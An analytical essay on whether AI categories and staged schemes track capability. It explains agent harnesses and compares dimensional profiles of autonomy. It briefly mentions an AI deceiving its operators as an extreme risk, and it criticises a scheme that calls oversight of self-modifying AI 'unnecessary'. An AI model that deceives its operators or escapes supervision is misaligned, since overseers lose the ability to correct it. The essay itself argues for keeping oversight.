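# Machine learning, AI, agentic AI and self-modifying AI: do the categories track real differences in capability?

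## What machine learning, AI, agentic AI and autopoietic AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field concerned with machines that predict, classify, write, decide or act in ways that would otherwise require human intelligence. Machine learning is a branch of that field. "Agentic AI" is a more recent label for AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with limited supervision, and some writers use "autopoietic AI" for systems that modify or produce themselves. Many writers present the four in this order, as a series in which each label stands for a more advanced kind of machine than the last. But the series mixes a field and one of its branches with two kinds of system, which makes it hard to tell whether the series tracks capability. Capability here means what a system can accomplish, measured by its success on tasks under stated conditions.

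### Where the four labels come from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states, provides a standard definition of an AI system. It defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs (predictions, content, recommendations, decisions) that can affect the world around it. A learned spam filter and a chatbot both meet the definition. The OECD lists machine learning among the techniques that fall under AI, along with knowledge-based approaches, in which people write down the facts and rules that the system applies.

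In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from data instead of from rules written by hand, as in the knowledge-based approach. For example, a programmer could build a medical adviser without writing any rules that lead from symptoms to a diagnosis, by collecting thousands of past cases with their diagnoses and running a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the records. Nearly all the systems now in the news use one version of machine learning, called deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, explains that in deep learning, data pass through layers of simple processing nodes, and each connection between nodes has a strength, or weight. When the network makes mistakes in training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The trained network with its weights is a model. A large language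 model, the kind behind today's chatbots, is one trained on enormous quantities of text.

So machine learning is a subset of AI, which also includes systems that don't learn. Going from machine learning to AI only widens the category, so that step cannot by itself be a gain in capability. Writers who order the series this way probably use "AI" to mean something narrower, such as chatbots and image generators, and they should name that instead.

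"Agentic" is harder to define, and no definition is universally accepted, as CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an explainer from the French data protection authority, points out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven influential definitions dating from 1995 to 2024. The earliest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. A definition that Shavit and colleagues proposed in 2023 is much stricter. It requires that the system's actions keep advancing its goals over a long period, without anyone having specified its behaviour in advance. A representative recent definition, from the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), covers an AI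 that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain results, and acts on its environment (for example, by creating files or delegating work to other agents) with little or no human oversight.

The OECD's *what agentic AI is and does* uses the term more narrowly still. It calls a single system that perceives, acts and uses tools towards a goal an "AI agent", and generally reserves "agentic AI" for several such agents that split up a task and coordinate over long periods. Industry mostly uses the two terms interchangeably, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the working paper. The OECD paper also separates agency from autonomy, the degree to which a system acts without human direction. By this distinction, the thermostat has autonomy but not agency, because it runs all winter without human direction but cannot reason about goals.

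All 18 sources defining agents that the working paper compares mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or input, according to PPC Land. This fits common usage, since people call a system agentic because of what it does over a stretch of time and what its builders have connected it to, and rarely because of the technique inside. A system of hand-written rules can be an agent, and researchers were building agents long before large language models existed. A company can also use the same model in a plain chatbot and in an agent.

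"Autopoietic" comes from "autopoiesis", a term based on the Greek for self-production. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced it in 1972 to describe the chemistry by which living cells maintain themselves. *Cognition from life* describes an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components, which in turn regenerate the network and mark it off as a distinct unit. *Toward aitiopoietic cognition*, which compares living systems with machine-learned ones, stresses that a cell keeps making the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The definition does not include success at tasks. Writers who apply the word to AI generally use it more loosely, to mean software that changes its own weights or code.

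### How a present-day agent works

Most systems that people now call agents are built around a large language model, but the model alone, which takes in text and returns text, is not an agent. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, explain that a model by itself does not keep up a continuing loop of interaction, and that it lacks, at a minimum, a memory to carry information from one call to the next and tools to act with. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call it a "stateless inference engine". Its weights stay fixed after training, and when it receives a second question, it has no access to the first unless other software sends the first one again.

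That other software is the scaffold. Engineers increasingly call it a harness, as in the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" that *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) takes over from an earlier writer. Some authors reserve "scaffold" for what the builders assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it, but Gertler and colleagues find that in practice the two do not stay apart. Ren and colleagues put the same idea in symbols:

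A = (θ, Σ)

Here A is the agent, θ (theta) stands for the weights of the model and Σ (sigma) for the scaffold. The scaffold has four parts:

Σ = (p, m, T, g)

Here p stands for prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives; m for memory, including the rules for storing and retrieving it; T for tools and the interfaces the model uses to call them; and g for control logic, which routes and schedules the work and enforces safety limits. In the full notation, each symbol has a time index because any of these components may change over the system's life.

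Ren and colleagues deliberately leave X, the temporary working state, out of A. X includes the conversation so far, a half-finished plan and the output of the last command. It strongly influences what the agent does next, and the probability that the agent takes some action a depends on all three quantities, written π(a | X; θ, Σ). But the system typically discards or resets X when the task ends, so X is not part of the agent's lasting make-up. If an agent discovers halfway through a job that the test files are in an unusual folder, only X changes. Formal accounts of self-modification start from lasting changes to θ or Σ.

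The environment is also outside A. For a coding agent it includes the code under repair, so Gertler and colleagues exclude that code from the scaffold. They admit that the line between model and scaffold is less clean than in the notation, because developers now do the final rounds of a model's training with particular scaffolds. θ is then partly fitted to one Σ and might do less well inside another.

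The parts of an agent work together in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first builds a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the folder and permissions the agent is working with, and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool request, and control then returns to the user.

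A single user request may trigger hundreds of tool calls, and Codex sends the accumulated history with each one. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the software replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a set length. Without this loop of tool calls, the system would answer once and stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) classifies such a system as a generator rather than an agent.

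Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival coding agent, lists six steps that may follow the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads those files, edits them and runs the tests again. In a web shop, for example, a test might fail because an order total is a penny short. The first tool call returns an error message with the name of the test. With that message in the prompt, the model requests a search for the code that adds up orders. Once it has the file, the model proposes a change to the line that rounds the price, the scaffold writes the change to disk, and the tests pass on the second run. Throughout, the model only produces text, and the scaffold carries out the commands in it.

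| Part | What it is in the repair job | What the next session finds |
|---|---|---|
| θ, weights | The trained model that turns the text so far into the next request or message | The same weights |
| p, prompts | Standing instructions, including the project's conventions | The same, unless someone edits them |
| m, memory | Notes from earlier sessions | Possibly one more note |
| T, tools | Searching, reading, editing, running commands | The same tools |
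| g, control logic | The loop itself and the permission checks | The same logic |
| X, working state | The error message, the opened files, the conversation | A fresh start |
| Environment, outside A | The web shop's code | The repaired file |

The memory row covers a way for an agent to make small changes to its own scaffold. Claude Code, an ordinary commercial product, can save things it learns while working, such as a user's preferences, to a file. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever comes first, load at the start of every later session. If the agent saves a note that this shop stores prices in pennies, the note outlasts X and becomes part of Σ.

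### Nested classes, ranked stages and separate dimensions

A classification scheme usually implies a theory about the things it sorts. Kwasnik makes this point in *The Role of Classification Structures in Reflecting and Building Theory*, using the periodic table as one example, and then compares hierarchies, trees and faceted classifications. Taxonomies of AI take three broadly similar forms, and each commits its author to a different claim.

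One way to arrange the categories is as nested classes. Deep learning is part of machine learning, which is part of AI, so whatever is true of all AI systems is also true of machine learning and deep learning systems. Nesting does not imply a ranking, just as a poodle is a kind of dog and not a more advanced stage of dog.

Ranked stages do imply an order from lower to higher. The best-known example is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale of driving automation, which has six levels, starting from zero, where the human driver does everything. The ranking makes sense because all six levels are ordered by the same measure, the share of the driving that the vehicle takes over.

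The remaining form scores a system on each of several dimensions without combining the scores, so the result is a profile rather than a rank. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to affect the environment), goal complexity and generality to profile systems as different as a Waymo self-driving car and the Go program AlphaGo. The OECD definition is similar in that it treats autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment as matters of degree. Adaptiveness here means how far a system's behaviour can change durably once it is in use.

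The series from machine learning to autopoietic AI looks like a set of ranked stages, but its terms classify systems in different ways. Machine learning is a subset of AI, although the series lists it first. "Agentic" describes systems that rate highly on one or more dimensions, especially autonomy. "Autopoietic" names a form of organisation, which a system either has or lacks. Anyone defending the series as ranked stages needs to supply a single measure that rises at each step, and it is not obvious what that measure would be.

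### Three questions to ask of a category

A category with untidy origins can still be informative about capability, and three questions help to judge whether it is. The first, which applies only to ranked stages, is whether each higher stage includes everything below it, as readers will assume. At least one program from the early 1980s fits that assumption poorly. EURISKO, written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, stored its own problem-solving rules as objects that it could rewrite and test. Ren and colleagues include it in their history of self-improving systems, but note that its success depended heavily on a human user who weeded out the bad rules. EURISKO modified itself, but it had no large trained network and a far narrower range of abilities than a modern chatbot. If a system can have the defining feature of the top stage and lack much of what the lower stages are supposed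 to provide, the stages do not build on one another.

A second question about any category is whether it helps predict what a system can do once one knows which model is inside. Suppose an analyst has θ and a good record of how the model performs on its own. Being told that the system is "agentic" may improve the forecast a great deal, or hardly at all, or only when the analyst also learns which tools and memory the scaffold provides, in which case the improvement comes mostly from those details and not the label. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) examines a closely related question, whether a bare model's answers reveal how an agent built on it will behave, and treats it as an open empirical one. The bare model and the agent can differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. For example, a model filling in a questionnaire gets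 a short prompt and returns a sentence, while the same model inside an agent may get pages of tool output and return commands, which the scaffold then executes.

A small change, such as granting one more tool, can move a system from one category to another. Anthropic's documentation states that tools are what make Claude Code agentic, and that without them the model could only respond with text. So a developer who adds a loop and a tool for running commands to a chatbot has moved it from "AI" to "agentic AI" without changing the model's weights. If the developer also lets it write a file of notes for its own later use, it becomes self-modifying on a literal reading of the term.

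Such a jump counts against a category only if the label changes while what the system can do stays the same. A small change can have a large effect, as when water cools by one degree and freezes, and a single tool could in principle open up a whole class of tasks. The answer to this question therefore depends on the answer to the one about prediction. Autonomy is the easiest property to change. A Claude Code user can press Shift and Tab to switch from a mode in which the agent asks before every file edit and shell command to one in which a second program reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. The model and the tools stay the same, so a rule that sorted systems by their autonomy would have to specify the mode.

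## The view that AI systems develop in stages

People have good reasons to keep ranking AI systems in stages, even though it is hard to find one measure that rises at every step. A manager with no time to study test results can grasp that a product is at level 2 of 5. Two people who use the same levels can compare products without first agreeing on what every term means. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), of Google DeepMind, defend levels on similar grounds in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They based their levels on the scale of driving automation, which made it easier to discuss policy and progress for self-driving cars.

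Dividing progress towards AGI into levels also helps people plan for risks along the way, which they may neglect if they think of AGI as a single endpoint. Morris and colleagues attach different risks to different levels. They expect economic disruption once AI performs like a human expert across most tasks, and they place most of the extreme risks, such as an AI that deceives its operators, above that level. Some risks shrink at higher levels, because an expert-level system makes fewer plain mistakes. A planner who accepts this forecast knows roughly which safeguards to prepare and in what order. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, also from 2023, takes a similar approach. It matches containment and deployment measures to a model's dangerous capabilities, using levels based on laboratory biosafety levels.

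*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes a version for a large company's own agents. Reviewers assign each agent one of five capability levels, according to its progress in perception, reasoning, planning, action and adaptation. Each level caps the autonomy the company may allow, and the company can always allow less. An agent at the middle level is roughly as capable as a junior operator. The scheme also has five autonomy levels, a compromise between telling different behaviours apart and keeping the reviews manageable.

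Almost any agreed set of labels would bring these benefits. The argument for ordering the labels is that some abilities depend on others. An agent that repairs code over fifty steps needs a model that can read an error message and choose a sensible next command, because one bad choice can spoil every later step. A team of agents needs members that can each do their part. *Generative to Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, traces the adaptability and autonomy of agents to two more basic abilities, reasoning and interaction with tools and surroundings. Morris and colleagues likewise suspect that high autonomy may work well only in a system that can recognize when to ask a person for help.

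### What each scheme ranks

One popular scheme comes from Scott Graffius, a consultant and speaker on project management, who ranks advanced AI by who sets its goals. He wrote it for business readers on his own website and reports no tests of it. *Definitions of Advanced AIs* (2025) contains his own definitions, which he wrote after finding no standard ones in more than 100 papers, articles and reports. A month later, *Navigating the Spectrum of Advanced AI* (2025) arranged them as a progression. People give agentic AI its goals. Autonomous AI can set or adjust its goals within limits, like Rosie the robot in *The Jetsons*. Autopoietic AI generates its own aims and its own structure, like the machines in *The Matrix*. Graffius says only agentic AI is on the market, and one of his examples is Anthropic's Claude with Computer Use, which operates a computer by reading the screen and controlling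 the mouse and keyboard. Waymo's driverless taxis do not qualify as autonomous AI in his scheme, because people set their objectives and where they may drive.

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026), a theoretical paper in the journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, also makes goals the criterion but draws the line lower down. It argues that agentic AI is a break with language models and with earlier software agents, and not an extension of them, because an agentic system can revise its own goals. The paper expresses this as a rule for updating a goal:

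Gₜ₊₁ = f(Gₜ, Sₜ, Δ, Eₜ)

Here Gₜ is the current goal, Sₜ is the system's record of its situation, Δ is the gap between the predicted and observed outcomes, and Eₜ represents the current constraints, such as a time limit. The function f turns these into the next goal. In the paper's example, an agent starts with the goal of surveying agentic AI in finance. Its search finds few papers, so Δ is large, and it changes the goal to surveying agentic AI in general, with a subsection on finance.

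It is not clear that this is a break. A person still asked for the survey and set the time limit, and a research assistant who widened a topic after a search that found little would be doing ordinary work. The new goal may exist only in the agent's working state and disappear when the job ends. The paper's timeline runs from the reactive systems of the 1980s to the present, and it explicitly presents the last stage as a convergence of older strands, not a sudden leap. Gradual engineering can still produce a new kind of system. But by Graffius's definition, an agent that adjusts its goals within limits would already be autonomous AI, which he believes nobody sells.

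Other writers separate the later stages by the number of agents. Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee (2025), in *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI*, start with generative AI, which produces text or images on request. An AI agent adds tools and a loop so that it can carry out a narrow task. Their top stage, agentic AI, is a coordinated team of agents, as in the OECD's usage. They compare a smart thermostat with a smart home, where separate agents handle the weather forecast, energy prices and security. The distinction can help engineers avoid building a team of agents for a job that one could do, or giving one agent a job that needs a team. But the number of agents doesn't measure how well they do the job.

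Wu, You and Du (2025), in *AI Generations*, sort systems mainly by where they operate. AI 1.0, or Information AI, recognises patterns in data. AI 2.0, or Agentic AI, makes decisions in digital settings, and their examples include the Go program AlphaGo and automated trading systems. AI 3.0, or Physical AI, operates in robots and vehicles. AI 4.0, or Conscious AI, would choose its own goals, organise its own training and possibly be conscious. Wu and colleagues put agentic AI before robots because they expect planning methods from digital settings to prepare machines for the physical world. But autonomous robots are much older than today's agents. Sapkota and colleagues mention an early one, the Stanford Cart, which ran on fixed control rules. Wu and colleagues could answer that their Physical AI has to plan under uncertainty, which such machines did not do.

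The boundaries between the generations are hard to apply, even for sympathetic readers. In an editorial summarising the scheme, *Narrow and general intelligence*, Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026) describe AI 1.0 as mostly logic and rules, and assign deep learning's breakthroughs in vision to AI 2.0. Wu and colleagues themselves, however, discuss AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, under AI 1.0. They also call AI 4.0 speculative while presenting DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model, as an early prototype of it. DeepSeek has no body, so it would have nearly reached AI 4.0 without passing through AI 3.0, the embodied generation. They say it learns continuously, but the weights of such a model stay fixed once training ends.

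OpenAI's scheme ranks AI systems by the kind of work they can do. According to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), which relies on a Bloomberg report, the company described five levels to its staff in July 2024: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. Innovators can aid in invention, and an AI at the top level can do the work of an organization. OpenAI put its own systems at level 1 and close to level 2. That placement is long out of date, but the current level is unclear because the published definitions vary. In the document that Axios reproduces, agents are systems that can take actions, which OpenAI's Codex does whenever it edits a file. PYMNTS, a trade publication, defines agents more strictly, as systems that can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was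 in the list, since the company's founding mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

Morris and colleagues rank AI systems by comparing their performance with people's. A system is Emerging if it does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. It is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, Expert at the 90th, Virtuoso at the 99th and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. They rate narrow and general systems separately. In 2023, they rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, Superhuman as a narrow system. They rated ChatGPT only Emerging as a general system, although it was Competent at writing short essays and simple code. Models have improved so much since then that the 2023 ratings of general systems are now mainly of historical interest.

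Their scheme comes closest to measuring capability itself, but they leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, adds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), DeepMind researchers call the levels a first step and add a taxonomy of separate cognitive abilities.

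| Scheme | Stages, lowest first | Criterion | Top stage | Does any system occupy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffius | Agentic, autonomous, autopoietic | Who sets the goals | Autopoietic AI | No, it is hypothetical |
| Sapkota and colleagues | Generative AI, AI agents, agentic AI | Tool use, then the number of cooperating agents | Agentic AI | Yes, existing multi-agent systems |
| *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* | Reactive systems, agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, coordination standards, negotiation technologies, language-model agents, reflective agentic AI | Whether the system revises its own goals | Reflective agentic AI | It is emerging |
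| Wu and colleagues | Information, agentic, physical, conscious | Where the system operates, then self-direction | Conscious AI | No, though they call DeepSeek an early prototype |
| OpenAI, as reported by Axios | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organizations | Kind of work | Organizations | No, as of 2024 |
| Morris and colleagues | Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso, Superhuman | Performance against skilled adults | Superhuman | Narrow systems yes, general systems no, as of 2023 |
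| *Generative to Agentic AI* | Classical machine learning, generative AI, three grades of agentic AI | Autonomy | Fully autonomous agentic AI | Laws that require human oversight still constrain it |

### The same words at different heights

The position of "agentic" varies widely across the table. Graffius makes it the lowest stage, Wu and colleagues put it second of four, OpenAI puts agents third of five, and Sapkota and colleagues make it the highest. Graffius lists Claude with Computer Use as agentic AI, for example, but Sapkota and colleagues class it as an AI agent, one stage below agentic AI. The use of "autopoietic" varies just as widely. Graffius reserves it for hypothetical machines, whereas *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* describes current agents, which plan, act and evaluate the results in a loop, as "autopoietic circuits".

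Two schemes can put the same kind of system at different levels without conflicting, since a scheme that leaves out chatbots will naturally start with agents. It is more serious when they put the same things in opposite orders. OpenAI ranks innovators above agents, but Morris and colleagues have a separate scale of autonomy that puts an AI that drives scientific discovery at level 4 and a fully autonomous agent at level 5. AlphaFold does not fit OpenAI's order well, because it advanced biology without being able to hold a conversation, the ability that defines level 1. OpenAI could reply that it meant to rank only general-purpose systems.

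The scales also place self-improvement at different levels. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts self-improving AI in the middle of five levels, above an agentic language model and below "Baby AGI". *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) puts a system that fully evolves itself without human intervention at the top of three levels, above one that can already replace people in many tasks. The difference is partly one of definition. The five-level scale requires at least a week of measurable gains in one domain, which is much easier to achieve than complete independence from human developers. But a reader who sees only the label "self-improving" can't tell whether it means something less than AGI or something beyond it.

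The confusion arises mainly because most of the schemes rank several properties at once. Graffius compares his three types by where their goals come from, how they learn, how their parts coordinate and how much human oversight they have. These properties don't all increase together. He describes agentic AI as coordinating multiple processes and autonomous AI as typically a single system, so on this point his ranking conflicts with that of Sapkota and colleagues, who place systems with more agents at a higher stage.

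A spam filter might retrain itself every night on users' complaints, with nobody checking the result. A research agent might pick its own questions but have fixed weights and need approval for every command. The filter is ahead on learning and freedom from oversight, while the agent is ahead on goals. Graffius could still rank the agent higher, because he treats the source of goals as the clearest dividing line.

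But the source of a system's goals is a poor guide to its capability. Suppose a company runs two copies of the same coding agent, and a manager assigns bugs to one copy while the other chooses bugs from the same list. The second copy sets more of its own goals, but it doesn't repair bugs any better. Choosing worthwhile goals can take considerable ability, so a scheme could reasonably rank systems by how well they choose, but Graffius does not propose such a test of performance.

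### How far definitions of agentic AI agree

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) can help check whether the trouble is confined to a few eccentric schemes. Raji and Bashir searched for work from 2020 to 2025 on the governance of agentic AI, narrowed more than 3,000 results to 54 core publications, and kept the 21 that were peer-reviewed. They then listed which works mention each of eight attributes of agentic AI.

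| Attribute | Works that mention it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Goal complexity | 16 |
| Autonomy | 15 |
| Adaptability | 14 |
| Interaction with the environment | 14 |
| Learning | 13 |
| Workflow optimization | 9 |
| Multiple agents | 9 |
| Temporal coherence (consistent functioning over time) | 1 |

The works agree more than the totals suggest. Four of the 21 are listed with none of the attributes, and three of those four are legal articles that treat an agent as someone who acts for a principal, as an estate agent acts for a seller. Of the other 17, 16 mention complex goals and 15 mention autonomy. So the works that describe agentic AI in these terms mostly share the core idea of a system that pursues complex goals with little supervision.

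The works agree less on the attributes that the schemes use to separate their categories. Only nine mention multiple agents, which Sapkota and colleagues use to distinguish agentic AI from an AI agent. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* uses a system's ability to revise its own goals as the criterion, but this is not one of the eight attributes. Raji and Bashir define goal complexity in terms of definite goals that engineers build the system to reach. Only seven works mention all of the first seven attributes.

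These figures are rough. A work can describe an attribute as typical without requiring it, and Raji and Bashir note that some authors imply attributes that they do not list. The attributes also overlap, since the review's definition of autonomy already includes the ability to learn. The review covers only peer-reviewed work on governance, so it leaves out most of what companies publish. Still, it suggests that "agentic" is a useful word for a loosely related group of systems but a poor name for a stage with a clear minimum requirement.

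### Oversight at the top stage

In his comparison, Graffius describes human oversight of autopoietic AI as "highly limited or unnecessary", on the grounds that the system would evolve its own rules and structure. "Limited" and "unnecessary" are very different claims. Oversight might be limited because people cannot follow what a system does once it keeps rewriting itself, but that is a prediction about a machine nobody has built. Whether oversight is unnecessary depends on how much harm the system could do and how far people can trust its aims, and the ability to rewrite its own rules gives no assurance about either.

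Graffius's other entries suggest otherwise. He expects autopoietic AI to be highly unpredictable and difficult to constrain, lists a theoretical emergency off switch as the only control, and ends by urging organisations to build guardrails against it. He probably meant to describe what would happen to the human role, not to recommend giving it up. But a company that copied the entry on that role into its procedures would have a policy of relaxing supervision as the risk increased.

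This mistake is easy to make when one ranking covers both what a system can do and how much people are involved in its work. If each stage has less human involvement than the one below, the top stage has none by definition, and readers can mistake that definition for a finding about advanced machines. Morris and colleagues avoid this by rating autonomy separately from performance. In their account, greater capability "unlocks" higher autonomy, but people may prefer less autonomy for a given task. For example, a school might keep AI out of an exam however good the AI becomes.

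*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same point with a worked example. It varies the user's role over five levels while keeping one agent's model, tools and surroundings fixed, so the agent's abilities stay the same and its developer decides how much it does alone. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) criticises the autonomy levels of Morris and colleagues for describing how people choose to deploy a system rather than the system's own capacity for self-direction. That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure self-direction, but describing deployment choices is an advantage when writing safety rules, because it makes clear that people decided how the system would be used.

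### Stages as ideal types

Defenders of stages can reply that much of this criticism takes the stages too literally. Social scientists use the term "ideal type" for a deliberately simplified description that no real case fits exactly, such as a pure market economy. Stages of AI might work in the same way, and several papers present their stages this way. Wu and colleagues describe their generations as overlapping layers of capability that support one another, not as isolated steps. *How Far Are We From AGI* describes its levels as abstract guidelines. *AI Agents and Agentic AI* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review for manufacturing, traces five stages from rule-based expert systems to agentic AI, but also cites OpenAI's view that being agentic is a matter of degree.

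This reply handles borderline cases well. AI agents and agentic AI can be distinct types even if some systems fall halfway between them, just as day and night are distinct despite dusk. The reply also suits introductory teaching, because the lesson that agents typically add tools and a loop to a language model is true and useful.

Treating the stages as simplified ideal types can excuse blurred lines between them, but it does less to justify their order. Even a simplified ranking needs a criterion, as the levels of driving automation have. An ideal type of agentic AI can help a reader recognise such systems, but it gives no reason to place robots above trading systems, or self-chosen goals above expert performance.

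The reply is also hard to reconcile with the plan to match safeguards to stages. A company that requires human approval for every agent below a certain level has to know each agent's level, and it can't determine that from an ideal type that no real agent fits exactly. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* provides numerical thresholds that an auditor could test. Its agentic level, for example, requires at least three tools with 60 per cent success under mildly changed conditions, and its self-improving level adds a week of gains in at least one domain. A program that improved itself for a week at a single task, using no outside tools, would pass the test for gains but fail the tool requirement of the level below. Both results would be useful, but the auditor would have no obvious stage to put the program in.

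## The view that AI systems differ along several independent dimensions

If an auditor can't find the right stage for a program that improves itself but uses no tools, they could give it a high score for self-improvement and a low one for tool use. Several groups of researchers would give every AI system a profile of this kind. One system then ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system scores higher than the other on some dimension, neither ranks above the other, and which is better depends on what the system is for.

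### Four dimensions of agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide each of their four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) into levels from 0 to 5. They adapted the autonomy levels from those used for driving automation. At level 0, a system can act only as the person in charge dictates. At level 2, it automates a range of tasks, but the person in charge has to stay engaged and be ready to take control. At level 4, it does everything itself in certain circumstances, and at level 5 it needs no oversight. They warn against treating level 5 as a goal, because people would lose control of the system.

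The efficacy level comes from a grid that combines how much a system can change, from nothing to nearly everything, with where it acts. It may act in a simulation such as a board game, in a "mediated" setting where people have to carry out its suggestions, or in the physical world. A system that only observes gets 0. For other systems, each step up on either scale adds one level, so a robot with a few weak actions in a physical space scores 3, as does a program with complete control of a simulation.

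At level 1 of goal complexity, a system has a single goal that it can pursue directly. A level 3 system can break a goal into subgoals, and a level 4 system can balance and order many of them. A level 5 system also generates its own goals without limit. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe such a goal system as having "autopoietic characteristics", because it modifies and generates itself. Graffius uses "autopoietic" for a whole stage of AI, but here it describes the highest level of one dimension, which a system could in principle reach while confined to a simulation.

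Generality runs from one specialty, such as a single game, to the full range of human cognitive tasks. Level 3 requires success in several domains that draw on different abilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then score four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
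| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without help, but it can affect only a Go board. ChatGPT-3.5 handles a much wider range of requests, but a person starts each task and checks the answer. The Waymo car scores highest on efficacy because it acts directly on traffic, where mistakes may be irreversible. The two language models are long out of date, but the profiles still show how the method works.

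The systems in three of the six pairs can be ranked by how agentic they are overall. Claude with tools rates at least as high as both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on all four dimensions, and the Waymo car rates at least as high as AlphaGo on all four. Ranking the systems in the other three pairs requires deciding how much each dimension matters. For example, the Waymo car is ahead of Claude on autonomy and efficacy but behind on generality.

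These profiles describe a system in use, and the same model can have several. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing a system regularly, because its profile may change when developers add tools or memory, or release it to millions of users. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 tools for agents, treats autonomy as depending on how someone configures the agent, not on which tools it has.

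### The limits of a single scale of autonomy

Most classifications of autonomous machines give each machine a single level. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with this. Each level bundles characteristics that need not occur together, so many systems don't fit any level well. The car industry, for instance, has resorted to labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". The numbers also mean different things in different industries. A Level 3 car has a person ready to take over, but a Level 3 ship in one maritime scheme does not.

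A single level can also hide risk. People may assume that a Level 1 or 2 machine is safe, although it might operate in fast-changing surroundings or behave in ways its designers never specified, both of which make it harder for a person to supervise. Marketing can mislead too. Porter and colleagues point to the name "Autopilot" for a Level 2 system, and to evidence that such names make drivers think a system is safer than it is.

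The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) makes more modest claims for its scale than some of its imitators do. Its summary, *automated driving*, calls the levels descriptive and technical, and says they imply no order of arrival on the market. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* lists the levels' purposes, including clarifying the driver's role, settling the scope of laws and saving time in discussion. A single scale suits these purposes well, because a driver mainly needs to know who is responsible for watching the road. SAE (2026) kept the range from Level 0 to Level 5 in the September revision of the standard. The problems that Porter and colleagues describe mostly arise when people use such a scale to judge risk, or to compare a car with something that isn't a car.

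### INSYTE's eight dimensions

Porter and colleagues propose eight dimensions, which they match to the OECD's definition of an AI system. They group the dimensions in pairs covering design, function, environment and independence from people.

| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People have written every requirement as a rule | People have mostly stated only high-level objectives |
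| Adaptiveness | Works only where nothing is uncertain or changing | Handles many foreseen and unforeseen changes, and learns from them |
| Breadth | One type of task | Variants of many types of task |
| Depth | One routine step | Many very complex steps |
| Environmental diversity | Nothing else in the environment | Unlimited kinds of things and interactions |
| Environmental dynamism | Little or no change | Change that is high in at least two of frequency, speed and size |
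| Independence from intervention | A person must act continuously | No person needs to act in any intended use |
| Independence from oversight | A person must watch continuously | People review it only after an accident or incident |

"Adaptiveness" here covers more than lasting change after deployment. A system can reach level 4 by adjusting its plans as conditions change, even if it keeps nothing from the experience. Learning over time is a criterion only at level 5.

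Porter and colleagues criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for leaving adaptiveness out of their level descriptions and for merging freedom from intervention with freedom from oversight. A machine can have one without the other, for example if it rarely needs help but the law requires someone to watch it.

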